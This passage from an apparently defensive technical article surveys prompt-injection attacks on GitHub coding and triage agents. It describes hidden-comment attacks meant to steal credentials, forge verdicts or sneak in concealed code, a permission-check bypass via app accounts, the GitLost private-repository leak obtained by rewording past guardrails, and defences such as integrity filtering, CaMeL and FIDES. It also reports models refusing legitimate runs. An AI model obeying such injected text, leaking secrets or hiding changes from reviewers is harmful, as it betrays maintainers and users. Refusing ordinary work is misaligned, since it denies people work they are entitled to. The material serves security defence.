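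Stealing credentials was the most common aim, with 19 attacks. Eight were meant to forge an agent's verdict, and 16 to make the agent do some other job for the attacker. One of these 16 resembles the stranger's comment in the example. It required no technical exploit, only that the agent treat a user's request as a specification. A small project had a bot that turned its users' requests into issues, which a coding agent then implemented. One user's request for a new command contained hidden text asking that the command award a million points whenever anyone ran it, and that the agent not mention this during review.

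Blocking new accounts would not have helped much, because the attackers' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches old issues for background could still read them.

The classifiers' results are also relevant to anyone considering a language model as a filter. Of the items that went to manual review, the classifiers had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but reviewers confirmed only 32 of those. Reviewers found another eleven attacks among items the classifiers had given a milder label. Attacks that either model dismissed never reached a reviewer, so the total of 43 could be too low even for HTML comments.

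### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo then tested whether the 43 attacks would work. They gave each attack to five models, each playing the agent that the attack targeted. The models had mock tools that recorded what they tried to do without carrying it out. Each model saw every attack twice, once as written and once without its HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs.

Four of the models never followed the attacker. The fifth, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest, complied wholly or partly with eight attacks (19%), seven of them aimed at issue triage agents. It followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict, compared with four of the 19 attempts to steal credentials. Projects tend to choose small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue, so the agents most exposed to strangers are likely to run on the weakest models.

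The zeros for the other models are encouraging but less conclusive than they look, because each model faced each attack only once. A model that follows one attack in fifty would have about a 40% chance of following none of the 43.

Resisting the attack sometimes blocked legitimate work too. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs on the original text, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. A stranger who can't steer such an agent may therefore still be able to stop it from handling an issue. Some of the refusals had another cause, since Opus also returned nothing in six of the runs without hidden text.

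With HTML comments removed, none of the attacks succeeded. The design nearly guaranteed this result. The search had found only attacks in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed the attacks. The researchers also counted a response as compliance only if the model didn't take the same action on the stripped version. The test shows that stripping comments would have stopped these 43 attacks, but it gives no evidence about instructions in plain view or in other invisible elements, such as the one Trail of Bits used.

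### Markers that anyone can type

In 178 projects, agents and the scripts around them leave each other notes in HTML comments. This was the most common use of hidden text, and the researchers hadn't expected it. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task. In another, a script looks for a marker that names a particular Copilot agent and sends the issue to that agent. The rate of such markers in new issues and pull requests grew fivefold between June and September 2026.

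People close to the projects wrote nearly all of these markers. But a marker is ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can copy one from an earlier issue into a new comment. GitHub will record the stranger as the author, but that helps only if the agent or script checks the author before acting. A script that only searches the thread for the marker doesn't.

A forged claim on a task might only keep the project's agents away from it. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo also found 47 markers that record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check. If a project's tooling merges whatever carries its approval marker, a stranger could get a change merged by pasting that marker.

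The researchers don't know how many of the ten projects are vulnerable to this, because they didn't check whether the code that reads the markers also checks who wrote them. They saw no attack that copied a project's real marker. The closest was a hidden note in one of Microsoft's repositories, which claimed that someone had already reviewed the issue and told the triage agent to let it through, but the attacker had made up the note's format. Still, anyone can learn the real format by reading a project's threads, and the attackers who named their targets' tools had already done more research than that.

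Markers therefore need their own line in the route list. It should cover every fixed phrase that the workflow files, scripts and agent prompts look for in issues or comments, what happens when they find it, and whether they check who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo recommend accepting markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set. They advise against stripping all hidden text, because that would also disable the project's own markers, and suggest removing only the hidden text that outsiders wrote.

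### Instructions in plain view

The census doesn't measure how often people try to steer agents with visible text. Nakibly and Babo deliberately excluded such text, along with commit messages, code and agent configuration files, and they describe their counts as lower bounds. The census would therefore have missed Guan's attack on Anthropic's action, which used a visible title.

The data also provide little evidence about review comments. None of the 43 attacks was in a comment, but the researchers' complete four-month collection contained only issues and pull requests. Comments came from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held about 2% as many issues as that collection. Attackers may prefer issues, which triage agents read as soon as they arrive, but with so few comments in the sample, finding no attacks in them is weak evidence that attackers avoid comments.

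Visible attacks would be much harder to count. Text hidden from people but addressed to an agent is at least suspicious, so researchers can start by searching for it. Visible requests for new packages are common on GitHub, and most people who make them want the package. The stranger in the example controls the requested package, but nothing in the comment reveals that. The researchers' software would not have flagged the comment because it contains no hidden text, and a careful human reviewer who saw only the comment would probably not have flagged it either.

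## Choosing who may start the agent

A project can decide whether its coding agent should act on a request by checking which account made it. The wording isn't a reliable guide, because a stranger's request can look exactly like a useful one. Before the model reads anything, software can check GitHub's records to see who caused the event, and a persuasive comment can't change those records.

### How the check works

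Developers often call this check a gate. It has four steps.

1. Identify the account behind the event. For a new comment, this is the commenter. For an edited comment it is whoever made the edit, and people with the Write role can edit anyone's comments. If the maintainer in the example fixed a typo in the stranger's comment, a workflow that listens for edits would check her account and then give the agent the stranger's request. Listening only for new comments avoids this. When one workflow starts another, the account may be GitHub's own automation bot, even if a person began the chain.

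2. Look up that account's permission on the repository. The software queries GitHub during the run, so a role that an administrator removed this morning no longer counts.

3. Compare the permission with the required level. For an agent that can push, the obvious requirement is write access, because anyone who passes could have pushed the same change themselves.

4. Refuse the run unless the level is high enough. The software should also refuse if the lookup fails, or if the account is of a kind its programmers didn't expect.

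Of the four commenters in the example, only the maintainer passes.

### Permission and author association

Some workflows skip the lookup and check the author association instead. This is tempting because GitHub includes the association in the event, so a single condition in the workflow file can test it. Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit, does this in *Gemini Dispatch*, a workflow that runs Google's Gemini CLI agent. The workflow accepts a comment that begins with the agent's name if the author is an OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR.

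Of these labels, only OWNER implies that the account can push, so the triage collaborator in the example would pass an association check but fail a permission check. So would a technical writer who belongs to the organisation but has only the Read role, which GitHub recommends for people who just want to view or discuss a project. GitHub would label her a MEMBER, just like the maintainer.

In Flutter's workflow, a comment that begins with the agent's name and "/approve" starts a job with permission to change the repository's contents. Unless a later step checks again, a collaborator with the Triage role could start that job.

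The two checks are easy to confuse. According to a note in *Claude Code Review*, a workflow from the router software project OpenWrt, the job runs only for "users with write access", but the condition below the note tests the same three labels as Flutter's. The mistake probably matters less there because the job's token lets it read the code and comment on pull requests but not push, and Claude Code Action normally checks permissions itself afterwards.

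An association check is still a useful first filter because it rejects strangers and past contributors before GitHub starts a machine. But if the agent can push, the workflow should also look up the commenter's permission.

### What the vendors allow by default

GitHub tightened the rules for starting Copilot on 5 August 2025. Since then, according to GitHub, Copilot has changed a pull request only when someone with write access explicitly mentions it in a comment. GitHub said it was responding to user feedback, and told users that they would have the final say on what Copilot changed, though other people could still comment. The mention shows that a comment is meant as a request, and write access shows that its author is entitled to make one.

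GitHub has since added automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or in response to events. Events from users without write access don't trigger them unless the project changes a setting. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to its creator, who can't approve them. If the maintainer set up an automation and let anyone trigger it, a stranger's issue could lead to a pull request attributed to her.

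Most other vendors also require write access by default. The details below for Claude Code Action come from Anthropic's *Security*. Those for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, come from OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, *Security* and *Codex code review in GitHub*. The defaults for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for writing agent workflows largely in ordinary language, come from a GitHub reference page and GitHub's *Triggers*. For Gemini CLI Action, a condition in each project's workflow file determines who may start the agent, so its row describes Flutter's.

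| Agent, and date of the documentation | Who can start it by default | What widens this | Bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent, June 2026 | Accounts with write access | A setting that lets other users' events start automations | No separate rule on GitHub's page about the agent's risks |
| Claude Code Action, June 2026 | Accounts with write access | `allowed_non_write_users`, with names or `*` for everyone | Refused unless `allowed_bots` lists them |
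| Codex GitHub Action, May and June 2026 | Accounts with write access | `allow-users`, with names or `*` | `allow-bots` admits GitHub's automation bot; `allow-bot-users` admits others by name |
| Codex hosted by OpenAI, May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini CLI Action in Flutter's workflow, undated | Comments from an OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR; new pull requests that don't come from forks | Editing the condition | Comments must come from a human user's account |
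| GitHub Agentic Workflows, May to July 2026 | Write, Maintain and Admin roles | `roles`, which can admit everyone; `forks`, for pull requests from forks | `bots` admits named bots |

In the hosted version of Codex, a comment that mentions `@codex` can start a task, and OpenAI says Codex can push a fix to the branch "when it has permission to do so". That refers to Codex's permission, and OpenAI's page doesn't specify what permission the commenter needs. A project should therefore test a mention from an account without write access before relying on hosted Codex.

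Anthropic also publishes a simpler component, `claude-code-base-action`, which runs the same agent but doesn't check who started it. A project that builds a workflow on this component has to add that check itself.

### The bot that anyone could create

A permission check that requires write access can still have an exception that lets outsiders in. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported that Claude Code Action's check accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]" without looking up what the account was allowed to do.

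GitHub gives these names to GitHub Apps, which are programs with their own accounts. The exception seems reasonable if you assume that a repository's administrators installed any app that acts on it. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue on a public repository that has never installed it, just as any person can. The bypass followed from this:

1. The attacker creates an app and installs it on a repository of their own.
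2. Using the app's token, the attacker opens an issue on the target repository.
3. GitHub names the app as the account behind the event.
4. The check finds "[bot]" at the end of the name and lets the run start.

Only one of Claude Code Action's two modes was vulnerable. Tag mode, which responds to people who mention `@claude`, had another check that queried GitHub for the account's type and refused any account that wasn't a human user. Agent mode, which runs a prompt the project has written in advance, lacked that check.

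RyotaK then showed how an attacker could use such a run to gain write access to a repository. Anthropic's Claude Code repository used agent mode to triage issues. An issue whose text imitated an error message could trick the agent into reading credentials from its own process and copying them into the issue. The attacker could then exchange the credentials for a token with write access to the repository's code and workflows. The repository for Claude Code Action had a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the code that other projects download when they use the action.

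RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the human-user check to agent mode. The November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Security* had already stated that bots couldn't start the action by default, so even someone who had carefully followed the documentation when setting up a workflow would have been exposed before the fix.

A project can recreate much the same vulnerability through its settings. Claude Code Action doesn't check the permissions of bots listed in `allowed_bots`, and the bots don't have to be installed on the repository. If the list includes `*`, any app that anyone creates may be able to start the agent on a public project. Anthropic warns about this and recommends listing bots by name. OpenAI's `allow-bot-users` setting doesn't accept `*`.

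### An example workflow open to everyone

RyotaK also found a way to gain access without an app. Anthropic's example workflow for triaging issues set `allowed_non_write_users` to `*`, with a note that this was necessary if people without write access created issues, which they usually do on public projects. Many repositories copied the setting from the example.

Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and advised using it only where the workflow had very limited permissions, such as a labelling job that could write only to issues. RyotaK argued that even this was unsafe, for three reasons. A token that can write to issues can edit issues that other people wrote. The run also needs an Anthropic API key, which is valuable to an attacker. Finally, the action published a summary of each run publicly, so an attacker could collect anything the agent leaked there.

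These weaknesses could let a stranger take over the repository in two stages. The stranger opens an issue, which starts the triage agent, and uses the issue's text to trick the agent into putting the job token in the public summary. The stranger then waits for somebody with write access to open an issue that mentions Claude, and uses the token to rewrite that issue before the coding agent reads it. The gate checks the person who opened the issue and correctly lets them through, but the agent reads the stranger's text. Timing would have made this attack harder, because a job token expires when its job ends.

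Attackers were exploiting variants of the misconfiguration in real projects before RyotaK's article came out in June 2026. On 17 February, an attacker exploited a similar misconfiguration in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent. GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's vulnerability research team, reported another project in which a user-controlled event started a Claude triage workflow with access to an Anthropic API key.

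Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, began removing secrets from the environment of programs the agent starts, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) also added an automated check to the action's repository. When a pull request introduces or changes `allowed_non_write_users`, the check posts a comment requesting a security review. Other projects could copy this, since a one-word change to a workflow file is easy to miss in review.

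### Which score belongs to which flaw

Secondary accounts disagree about the severity of these flaws (scored from 0 to 10 on the standard CVSS scale) and their identifiers (CVE numbers), mostly because several flaws in Anthropic's tools became public within a few months of each other.

| Flaw | Identifier | CVSS score | Version of Claude Code Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-name bypass and open example workflow | No CVE in RyotaK's disclosure | 7.8 | All fixes in v1.0.94 |
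| Malicious configuration file in a pull request | CVE-2026-47751 | 5.3 | Fixed in v1.0.74 |
| Triage collaborator's text in an authorised run | HackerOne #3918594 | 7.5 | Tested in v1.0.185 |
| Information disclosure in Claude Code itself | CVE-2026-21852 | 7.5 | Does not apply |

RyotaK reports that Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 and paid a total of $4,800 for them. The Hacker News (2026) gives the same score. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an advisory for the bot-name bypass.

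There is an advisory for the same action that is easy to mistake for it. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, credits a different researcher, reptou. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48540 · Github Actions · Anthropics/Claude-Code-Action* (2026) describes the flaw and gives its score. An attacker put a malicious configuration file in a pull request, and its code ran when someone with sufficient permission started the agent there. Even a perfect check on who may start the agent wouldn't have prevented this, because the person who started it had permission.

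Aviatrix, a cloud security vendor, links the bot-name bypass to CVE-2026-21852, but that CVE concerns the Claude Code program, not the action's check on who can start the agent. Underhill (2026), in *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, gives the correct score but writes that the check trusted any "GitHub Action", when it trusted any GitHub App. The difference matters because an outsider can create an app and use it on somebody else's repository, whereas a project chooses which actions its workflows run.

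The version numbers matter more than the scores to anyone running the action. A project that updated only to v1.0.74 would miss some of the later changes RyotaK describes. Even v1.0.94 doesn't fix everything, because Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a flaw that CodeAnt AI found in v1.0.185. Projects that pin the action to an exact version have to install these updates themselves.

### Answering newcomers

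Requiring write access prevents most people who use a public project from starting the agent. In the example, the triage collaborator noticed the faulty size check but can't ask the agent to fix it. For a coding agent this is a minor drawback, because someone with write access has to merge the fix anyway and can start the agent with one comment.

Requiring a maintainer to start every run is a bigger drawback for an agent that labels issues or answers questions. Newcomers open many of the issues, so the agent saves the maintainer much less work if she has to start it each time. A first-time user may also wait days for a reply the agent could have given in a minute.

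GitHub suggests giving these jobs to separate agents. In its guide for public repositories, a triage agent called Repo Assist runs on every new issue and pull request, including those from strangers. The project declares in advance what this agent may do, such as adding labels and posting comments, and the surrounding software blocks everything else. Agents that change code act only on trusted input.

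RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, advises against letting everyone start Claude Code Action, even with narrow permissions. This conflicts with GitHub's advice less than it seems to. GitHub assumes that a stranger may succeed in steering the triage agent and relies on software outside the model to limit the effects, whereas RyotaK found that the limits in Claude Code kept failing. Whether to open an agent to everyone therefore depends on whether its limits hold once the model is following an attacker's instructions. GitHub has an interest in saying that they do, because it is describing its own product.

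A reasonable policy is to let only people with write access start an agent that can push, and to let newcomers start other agents only if the project could accept the worst thing a run could do. For a well-confined triage agent, that might be a wrong label or a silly reply. But a wrong label isn't harmless if adding it starts the coding agent.

Letting anyone start the agent also costs money. OpenAI warns that strangers may use the project's API key to get free work, and gives the example of a project unrelated to cryptocurrency that suddenly receives many issues about mining Bitcoin. GitHub Agentic Workflows can limit how many times a workflow runs in a given period. It can also skip runs for events from owners, members and collaborators, so that a triage agent spends its budget on events from outsiders.

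For projects that want a narrower exception, Claude Code Action and the Codex GitHub Action both allow named users to start the agent without write access. A project might name the triage collaborator, but she could then cause pushes that her role forbids, and an administrator who reviewed the list of roles wouldn't see that she could. The exception might also outlast her role, because removing her from the project wouldn't remove her name from the workflow file. If the maintainers trust her to change code, giving her the Write role is clearer.

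GitHub Agentic Workflows can also hold a run until a designated person approves it. Newcomers could then ask the agent for help directly, as long as the approver reads what they wrote.

### What a correct gate leaves open

A gate controls which accounts may start a run, but not whose text the agent reads during it. OpenAI gives the example of a maintainer who starts Codex by adding a label to an outsider's issue. The maintainer passes the check, but Codex still reads text that the outsider wrote.

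Someone can also edit the text after the check. Anthropic handles this by ignoring later edits. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a `lock-for-agent` setting that locks an issue while the agent works on it. The setting has no effect on pull requests, because GitHub's interface for locking issues doesn't cover them, and the system skips them without a warning. Maintainers who turn it on may believe the conversation is frozen when people can still change the review comments that the coding agent is about to read.

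## Choosing which comments the agent may read

The maintainer who asks the agent to address the review comments has write access, so a correct gate lets her start the run. The software then has to handle the other three people's comments. It can exclude outsiders' comments, admit one after a maintainer has endorsed it, or let the agent take information from a comment under conditions that stop the comment from causing any action.

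Some projects rely on a warning in the prompt instead. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of agent workflows on GitHub, quotes an Azure repository's warning, which tells the agent to treat issue and comment text as untrusted and never to execute arbitrary instructions from it. The model may not follow the warning, and an agent that followed it exactly couldn't fix the size check.

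### Ranking comments by author

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a feature called integrity filtering, which handles both exclusion and endorsement. It gives every issue, pull request, comment and commit an integrity level, a rank that depends on who wrote the item and whether someone trusted has accepted it. The project chooses a minimum with the `min-integrity` setting. When the agent requests the comments on a pull request, a gateway between the agent and GitHub removes any below the minimum and passes on the rest. GitHub's reference page defines five levels, from highest to lowest:

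| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Content from an OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR; pull requests on public repositories that don't come from forks; everything in a private repository; content from recognised bots and from users the project lists as trusted |
| `unapproved` | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
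| `none` | Everything else, including content from accounts with no association |
| `blocked` | Content from accounts the project has blocked |

A project can set any of the first four as its minimum. Setting it to `none` admits everything except blocked content, which the gateway always removes. The default minimum on public repositories is `approved`. Private and internal repositories have no filter by default.

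Maintainers can raise or lower individual items. GitHub Next gives an order of evaluation that includes reactions but not refusal labels, while GitHub's reference page gives one that includes refusal labels but not reactions. Together they describe these steps:

1. The author's association, whether the item has been merged and whether the repository is private set the starting level.
2. If the author is on the list of trusted users or bots, the item rises to `approved`.
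3. If the item carries an approval label, such as "agent-approved", it rises to `approved`.
4. If a qualified person has added an endorsement reaction, by default a thumbs-up or a heart, it rises to `approved`.
5. If a qualified person has added a disapproval reaction, by default a thumbs-down or a confused face, it drops to `none` or another level the project has chosen. This overrides steps 2 to 4.
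6. If the item carries a refusal label, such as "do-not-automate", it drops to `none`. This overrides trusted users and approval labels.
7. If the author is on the blocked list, the item becomes `blocked`, and nothing can promote it.

Steps 2 to 4 never lower an item's level, so a merged pull request with an approval label stays at `merged`. Neither account covers an item that has both a refusal label and an endorsement reaction. A project that relies on refusal labels should test that combination.

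### The example thread at two thresholds

If the maintainer's project runs its agent this way, what the agent sees of her thread depends on the minimum:

| Commenter and request | Level | Minimum `approved` | Minimum `unapproved` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer: rename a function, add a test | `approved` | Visible | Visible |
| Triage collaborator: correct the size check | `approved` | Visible | Visible |
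| Past contributor: redesign the parser | `unapproved` | Removed | Visible |
| Stranger: add a package | `none` | Removed | Removed |

At `approved`, the agent receives the maintainer's two requests and the correction to the size check, which is exactly what she intended. Copilot's write-access rule would have dropped the correction. But the match is partly luck, because the filter has no record of which comments she agreed with. If the triage collaborator had also asked for something she disliked, the agent would have received that too.

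At `unapproved`, the agent sees the redesign request along with the others and may start replacing a parser that the maintainer hasn't decided to replace. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* recommends this level for sorting incoming issues, and `approved` or `merged` for workflows that change code. A minimum of `merged` would remove all four comments, including the maintainer's own, because nobody can merge a comment. That level suits an agent that tidies existing code without reading discussion.

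The gateway removes comments without telling the agent, so the agent might report that it had addressed every comment when it never saw two of them. But the gateway logs each removed comment's author and the reason for removing it, so the maintainer can check whether anything useful was dropped.

### The rules behind the filter

Integrity filtering is based on information flow control, a method from computer security that attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. In GitHub's version, each item and each agent has two labels, and each label is a set of tags. Secrecy tags record where data came from, such as a particular private repository. Integrity tags record how trustworthy it is. GitHub Next states a rule for reading and a rule for writing, which software can check by comparing sets:

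| Operation | Secrecy tags | Integrity tags |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads an item | Item's ⊆ agent's | Item's ⊇ agent's minimum |
| Agent writes to a destination | Agent's ⊆ destination's | Destination's ⊆ agent's |

A ⊆ B means that every tag in A is also in B, and A ⊇ B means the reverse. In both cases, the sets may be equal.

The levels fit these rules if each one includes the tags of the levels below it. The triage collaborator's comment has the integrity tags {unapproved, approved}, the past contributor's has {unapproved}, and the stranger's has none. If the agent's minimum is {unapproved, approved}, the past contributor's comment fails the reading rule because it lacks the "approved" tag.

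The writing rule limits where an agent may write once it has lowered its integrity label to read less trusted text. If it lowers its label to {unapproved} to read the redesign, for example, it may no longer write to a branch labeled {unapproved, approved}. GitHub's filter applies the reading rule to what the agent requests, and a separate list of permitted operations restricts what the agent may write.

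A label on data must also carry over to what the model produces from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that GitHub Next cites as a similar approach. By default, FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model read. One kind of label lists the people who could have written the data, and combining two such labels merges their lists. If the agent reads all four comments, its edits carry all four names, and a policy that allowed a push only when everyone listed had write access would block them.

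The policy would also block the edits if the agent had read only the maintainer's and the triage collaborator's comments, because the collaborator can't push. Applied strictly, it blocks the correction the maintainer wanted, so she needs some way to vouch for it.

### Endorsing a comment

Endorsement is a trusted person's decision to treat an untrusted item as trusted. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the natural way to endorse a single review comment is with a reaction, a feature available since version 0.68.2 that the project has to turn on. If the maintainer decides in favour of the redesign, she can add a thumbs-up to the past contributor's comment, and an agent with a minimum of `approved` will then receive the comment.

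Reactions still don't fully record which comments she agrees with. The filter admits a collaborator's comment whether or not she has reacted to it, but it admits a contributor's comment only if someone qualified has endorsed it. To exclude one of the collaborator's suggestions, she has to add a thumbs-down.

People also use a thumbs-up to say thank you. A maintainer who reacts to a stranger's comment out of politeness may not realise that she has let an agent that can push code read it. The project can reserve a rarer reaction, such as the rocket, for endorsement. Even then, the reaction shows only that the agent may read the comment, not whether the maintainer wants it to carry out the request or just reply. The comment's author might also edit it after the maintainer has endorsed it.

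Labels are less precise, because GitHub lets people label issues and pull requests but not individual comments. An approval label can let the agent read a stranger's issue but can't single out one comment in a thread. GitHub's reference page doesn't explain whether approving an issue also approves the comments under it.

Endorsing a comment once can replace approving each action the agent takes after reading it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmless email containing ten tasks. If a person endorses the email, the agent can do all ten. If the agent reads it without an endorsement, the person has to approve ten separate actions. The researchers built PRUDENTIA, an agent based on FIDES that can ask for either kind of approval, and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging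 tasks with planted attacks. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES's 75.7%.

No people took part in that test. The researchers counted the requests for a decision and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the attacks. The results show that endorsement can reduce interruptions, but they don't show how well people would decide what to endorse. A decision that allows ten actions deserves more care than one that allows a single action, especially if the text could contain something the person can't see.

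### Where the ranking goes wrong

Because the filter uses author association, it ranks the triage collaborator and an organisation member with only the Read role as `approved`, although neither can push. The filter is therefore not enough for a project that wants only people with push access to influence an agent that pushes.

Everything in a private repository starts at `approved`, so a contractor with read-only access ranks as high as the owner. Private repositories have no filter by default. An administrator could add one by setting the minimum to `approved`, but this would remove only items that somebody had blocked, refused or disapproved.

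Anyone with the Triage role can apply labels. GitHub describes a minimum level for people whose reactions count, but none for people who apply approval labels. The triage collaborator could therefore approve a stranger's issue for an agent that can push. An agent that labels new issues might be able to do the same. A stranger who manipulated the example project's issue labeller could get it to approve the stranger's own issue, so projects should keep approval labels off the list of labels an agent may use.

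The rules for reactions are only a little stricter. By default, reactions from owners, members and collaborators count, again including some people who can't push. Under the rules GitHub describes, the triage collaborator could even hide the maintainer's comment from the agent by adding a thumbs-down. A project can raise the requirement for reactions to `merged`, but that level applies to merged work rather than people, and GitHub doesn't explain on its reference page which accounts would meet it.

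GitHub treats content from its automation bot, github-actions, as `approved`, so a summary that the issue labeller posts under that name gets a higher integrity level than the stranger's issue it came from. The same happens when an agent reads a stranger's issue and then opens a pull request from a branch in the repository. Under the FIDES rule, the summary would keep the stranger's low integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating agents, likewise describes a design in which an agent treats injected content as untrusted when it arrives through another tool's output. A project that uses GitHub's filter should at least stop agents that may read low-integrity content from posting free text where an agent that can push will read it.

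The filter also lets through comments from a stolen maintainer account, which GitHub Next acknowledges would still rank as `approved`. Once the project discovers the theft, an administrator can add the account to an organisation-wide blocked list instead of editing every workflow. But setup steps that run before the agent starts use a simpler version of the filter that doesn't apply this list. If one of these steps copies the conversation into a file for the agent, the stolen account's comments may still reach the agent.

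Other text may bypass the ranking. GitHub's reference page describes a filter on the results of the agent's requests, but the text of the event that starts a run goes through a separate cleaning step. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this step disables mentions, converts HTML tags to a harmless form, removes links to untrusted sites and cuts very long text. It treats all authors the same way and would not change a plainly worded request for a package. GitHub's pages do not make clear whether the minimum level also applies to this text. A project can find out by opening an issue from an account with no association and checking whether the agent can quote it.

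### GitLost

Integrity tags concern whose text reaches the agent, while secrecy tags concern where the agent may share the information it has. GitHub Agentic Workflows tracks secrecy but doesn't yet enforce it, and GitHub Next warns that the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories.

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, demonstrated such a leak in July 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when a person or an automation assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

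The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files of a public repository and a private one and posted their contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi tried different wordings and found that one ordinary linking word got the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing.

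Levi calls the attacker "unauthenticated", though opening an issue requires a GitHub account. The account needs no role in the organisation. The demonstration used repositories under Noma's own account, so it shows that the leak is possible but not how many organisations run a similar workflow.

The agent had permission to read the private repository and to post a comment. A rule that covered both steps together would have prevented the leak. After reading the private repository, the agent would carry that repository's secrecy tag. The writing rule requires the destination to have every secrecy tag the agent carries, and the public issue has none, so the rule would forbid the comment.

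The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix. A project can still prevent this leak through its configuration. By default, the agent may read every repository that its credential can access. The `allowed-repos` setting can restrict the agent to the repository it works on. A credential that covers only that repository is safer, because it doesn't depend on the setting. Some of GitHub's own examples allow every repository under an owner, which would still permit the leak in an organisation with private repositories. IT Magazine's *GitLost* lists Noma's recommendations, which include giving agents only the permissions they need and restricting what they may post in public.

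These restrictions are needed even with a higher integrity minimum. A higher minimum might have kept an outsider's issue away from the agent, if it applied to the text that started the run. But some members of an organisation may not have access to one of its private repositories, and a request from one of them for that repository's contents would still rank as `approved`.

### Letting the agent use a comment without obeying it

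Excluding comments means the agent misses useful reports, and endorsing them takes a maintainer's time. Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by separating the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this design in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern.

A privileged model receives the maintainer's request and can call tools, but never receives an outsider's comment. A quarantined model reads the comment and has no tools. Ordinary software between them stores the quarantined model's answers in variables. The privileged model can refer to a variable by name, for example to put a summary into a reply, without reading its contents.

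CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds checks on those variables. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and calls the tools. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks the tags before every tool call. Willison's pattern keeps an attacker from adding an email to the plan, but the attacker might still change the recipient of an email already in it. The tag checks protect against that too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL needs no changes to the model, so a project could use it with a vendor's model.

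This would work well if the maintainer asked for a summary of the review comments. The program would fetch the comments, have the quarantined model summarise them and post the result. The stranger could spoil the summary but couldn't make the program push code. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses such agents and also concludes that an injection can make an answer wrong but can't add a tool call. It finds that secrets can still leak, however. If the plan uses an injected answer to choose between two branches, an attacker who sees which branch it took can learn something secret, even though no secret value was copied.

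"Address the review comments" is harder, because the right edits depend on the comments. Kolluri and colleagues note that a CaMeL plan can't depend on results that arrive during the run. The program could have the quarantined model write a patch and then commit it, but the patch would be untrusted data. A strict policy would block the commit, while a looser one would let a stranger's comments influence the committed code.

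FIDES offers two ways around this. The planner can open a variable and read the untrusted text, but the system then treats everything that follows as untrusted and refuses consequential actions. The planner can also ask the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, which a project may decide to accept from a stranger.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They counted 152 successful attacks on a basic agent. Without its policy checks, FIDES still allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening the untrusted variables. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES, and none succeeded against the basic agent either. The security therefore came from the checks, and FIDES's own contribution was to keep more of the agent's usefulness:

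| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the four groups weighted equally, completion fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with checks. Stronger models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". This may understate the loss, since Kolluri and colleagues cite both the CaMeL and FIDES papers for a reduction of up to 30% in completed tasks.

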